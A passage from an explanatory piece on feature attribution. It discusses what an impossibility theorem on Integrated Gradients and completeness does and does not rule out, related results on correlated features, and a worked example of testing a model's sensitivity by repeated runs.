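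The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they summarise it as ruling out any method that satisfies a small set of reasonable requirements. It doesn't apply to linear models, or to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature. The theorem also doesn't make IG scores wrong as contributions. In the table, 0.5 is exactly how much the output of models A and B rises between the baseline and the input, but it is a mistake to read this contribution as a sensitivity.

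Two other results sound similar but depend on different assumptions. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of correlated features, which can differ between equally good models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that scores for single features cannot represent some very simple functions of one correlated group, and proposes scoring groups of features instead.

The theorem also allows us to test the model directly by changing the feature and running the model again. Suppose we want to know whether the output ever moves by 0.01 while a feature rises by up to 0.05, and the model's slope never exceeds 1. If the output does move that far, it must differ from its starting value over at least a fifth of the range, so eleven random trials would detect a change with a probability of at least 1 − 0.8¹¹ ≈ 91%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that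 change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a small watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a similar guarantee takes about 20,000 runs.
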